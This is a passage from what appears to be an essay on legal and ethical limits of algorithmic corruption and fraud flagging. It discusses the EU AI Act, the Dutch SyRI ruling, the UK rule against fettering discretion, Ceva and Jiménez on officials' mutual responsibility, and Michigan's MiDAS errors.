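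The Act also gives national bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documentation kept under it. Since the 2026 amendments, they have to request it through the authority that supervises AI products. The documentation could show them how a high-risk score works, but they would still need a log to see which flags officials closed.

### The SyRI ruling

Human rights law can apply to systems that the AI Act does not regulate. SyRI, a Dutch system for finding welfare fraud and related offences, combined records from several public bodies and flagged people as worth investigating. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

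The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but objected that nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked. The state had kept the risk model secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour to it. The people whom SyRI reported were not automatically told, so they had little chance to defend themselves.

This is awkward for anti-corruption agencies, which have the same reason to keep their rules secret. They could argue that officials who handle public money must accept more scrutiny than people on benefits, and that contracts are not part of private life. That argument is strong for a flag on a tender but much weaker for a score that draws on an official's family ties and bank records. A Dutch district court's ruling does not bind courts in other countries, but the Convention applies across most of Europe.

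### The rule against fettering discretion

UK administrative law bars officials from "fettering" their discretion, which means following a fixed policy without considering the individual case. Zerilli argues that uncritical reliance on an agency's own algorithm probably breaks this rule. Reliance on an outside company's software may amount to improperly delegating the decision to that company. Zerilli also looked at six other countries, including France, Germany and the United States, and found that legal concerns about automation bias had not been prominent in any of them.

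The rule protects better against deference to flags than against their selective use. A firm that loses a contract because an official blindly followed a flag has a reason to go to court, but nobody has a similar reason when an official quietly closes a flag on a friend.

It also limits one obvious remedy for favouritism, which is to make officials investigate every flag above a certain score. Unless a statute imposes that duty, an agency that adopts it as an inflexible policy may be fettering its officials' discretion. A safer policy would be to investigate such flags by default and require signed, written reasons for each exception, though this still leaves some room for favours.

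### Responsibility for one's own institution

Ceva and Jiménez argue that officials owe one another a justification for how they use their powers, and they object to treating corruption only as rule-breaking for an outside body to detect. In their example, an officer at a job centre offers an interpreting job to a qualified acquaintance so that the acquaintance can repay a private debt to the officer. This may break no formal rule and leave nothing for software to flag, but the officer could not defend the reason to colleagues.

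They argue that automation can weaken this mutual responsibility in several ways. Officials who expect software to catch misconduct may stop watching for it. If they don't understand a score, or can't examine it because of a company's trade secrets, they can't explain a decision that depends on it. Constant checking may also make honest staff feel that nobody trusts them.

MiDAS, a system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud in Michigan, illustrates the danger. Before it was introduced, officers interviewed claimants and could clear up misunderstandings. Between 2013 and 2015, MiDAS wrongly flagged more than 34,000 people for fraud. Investigations later found that about 90% of its fraud determinations were inaccurate. Staff sent to defend the accusations at hearings sometimes could not produce evidence for them.

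MiDAS is good evidence that staff can lose the ability to explain their own agency's decisions, but weaker evidence that flags make officials care less about corruption, because nobody measured that effect there. Relying on colleagues also has limits. Many Brazilian civil servants disliked having to investigate one another, and in Madagascar the colleagues best placed to notice the customs scheme included people running it.

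Ceva and Jiménez suggest that the software could still be used to identify officials whose roles expose them to particular pressure, so that colleagues can support them before anything goes wrong. Officials would keep the main responsibility for investigating. An agency could try this with its own procurement staff, for example by having two colleagues discuss each flagged tender with the buyer before the tender goes to an outside auditor. That conversation could also warn a guilty buyer, so the agency would have to send the auditor a copy of the flag first.
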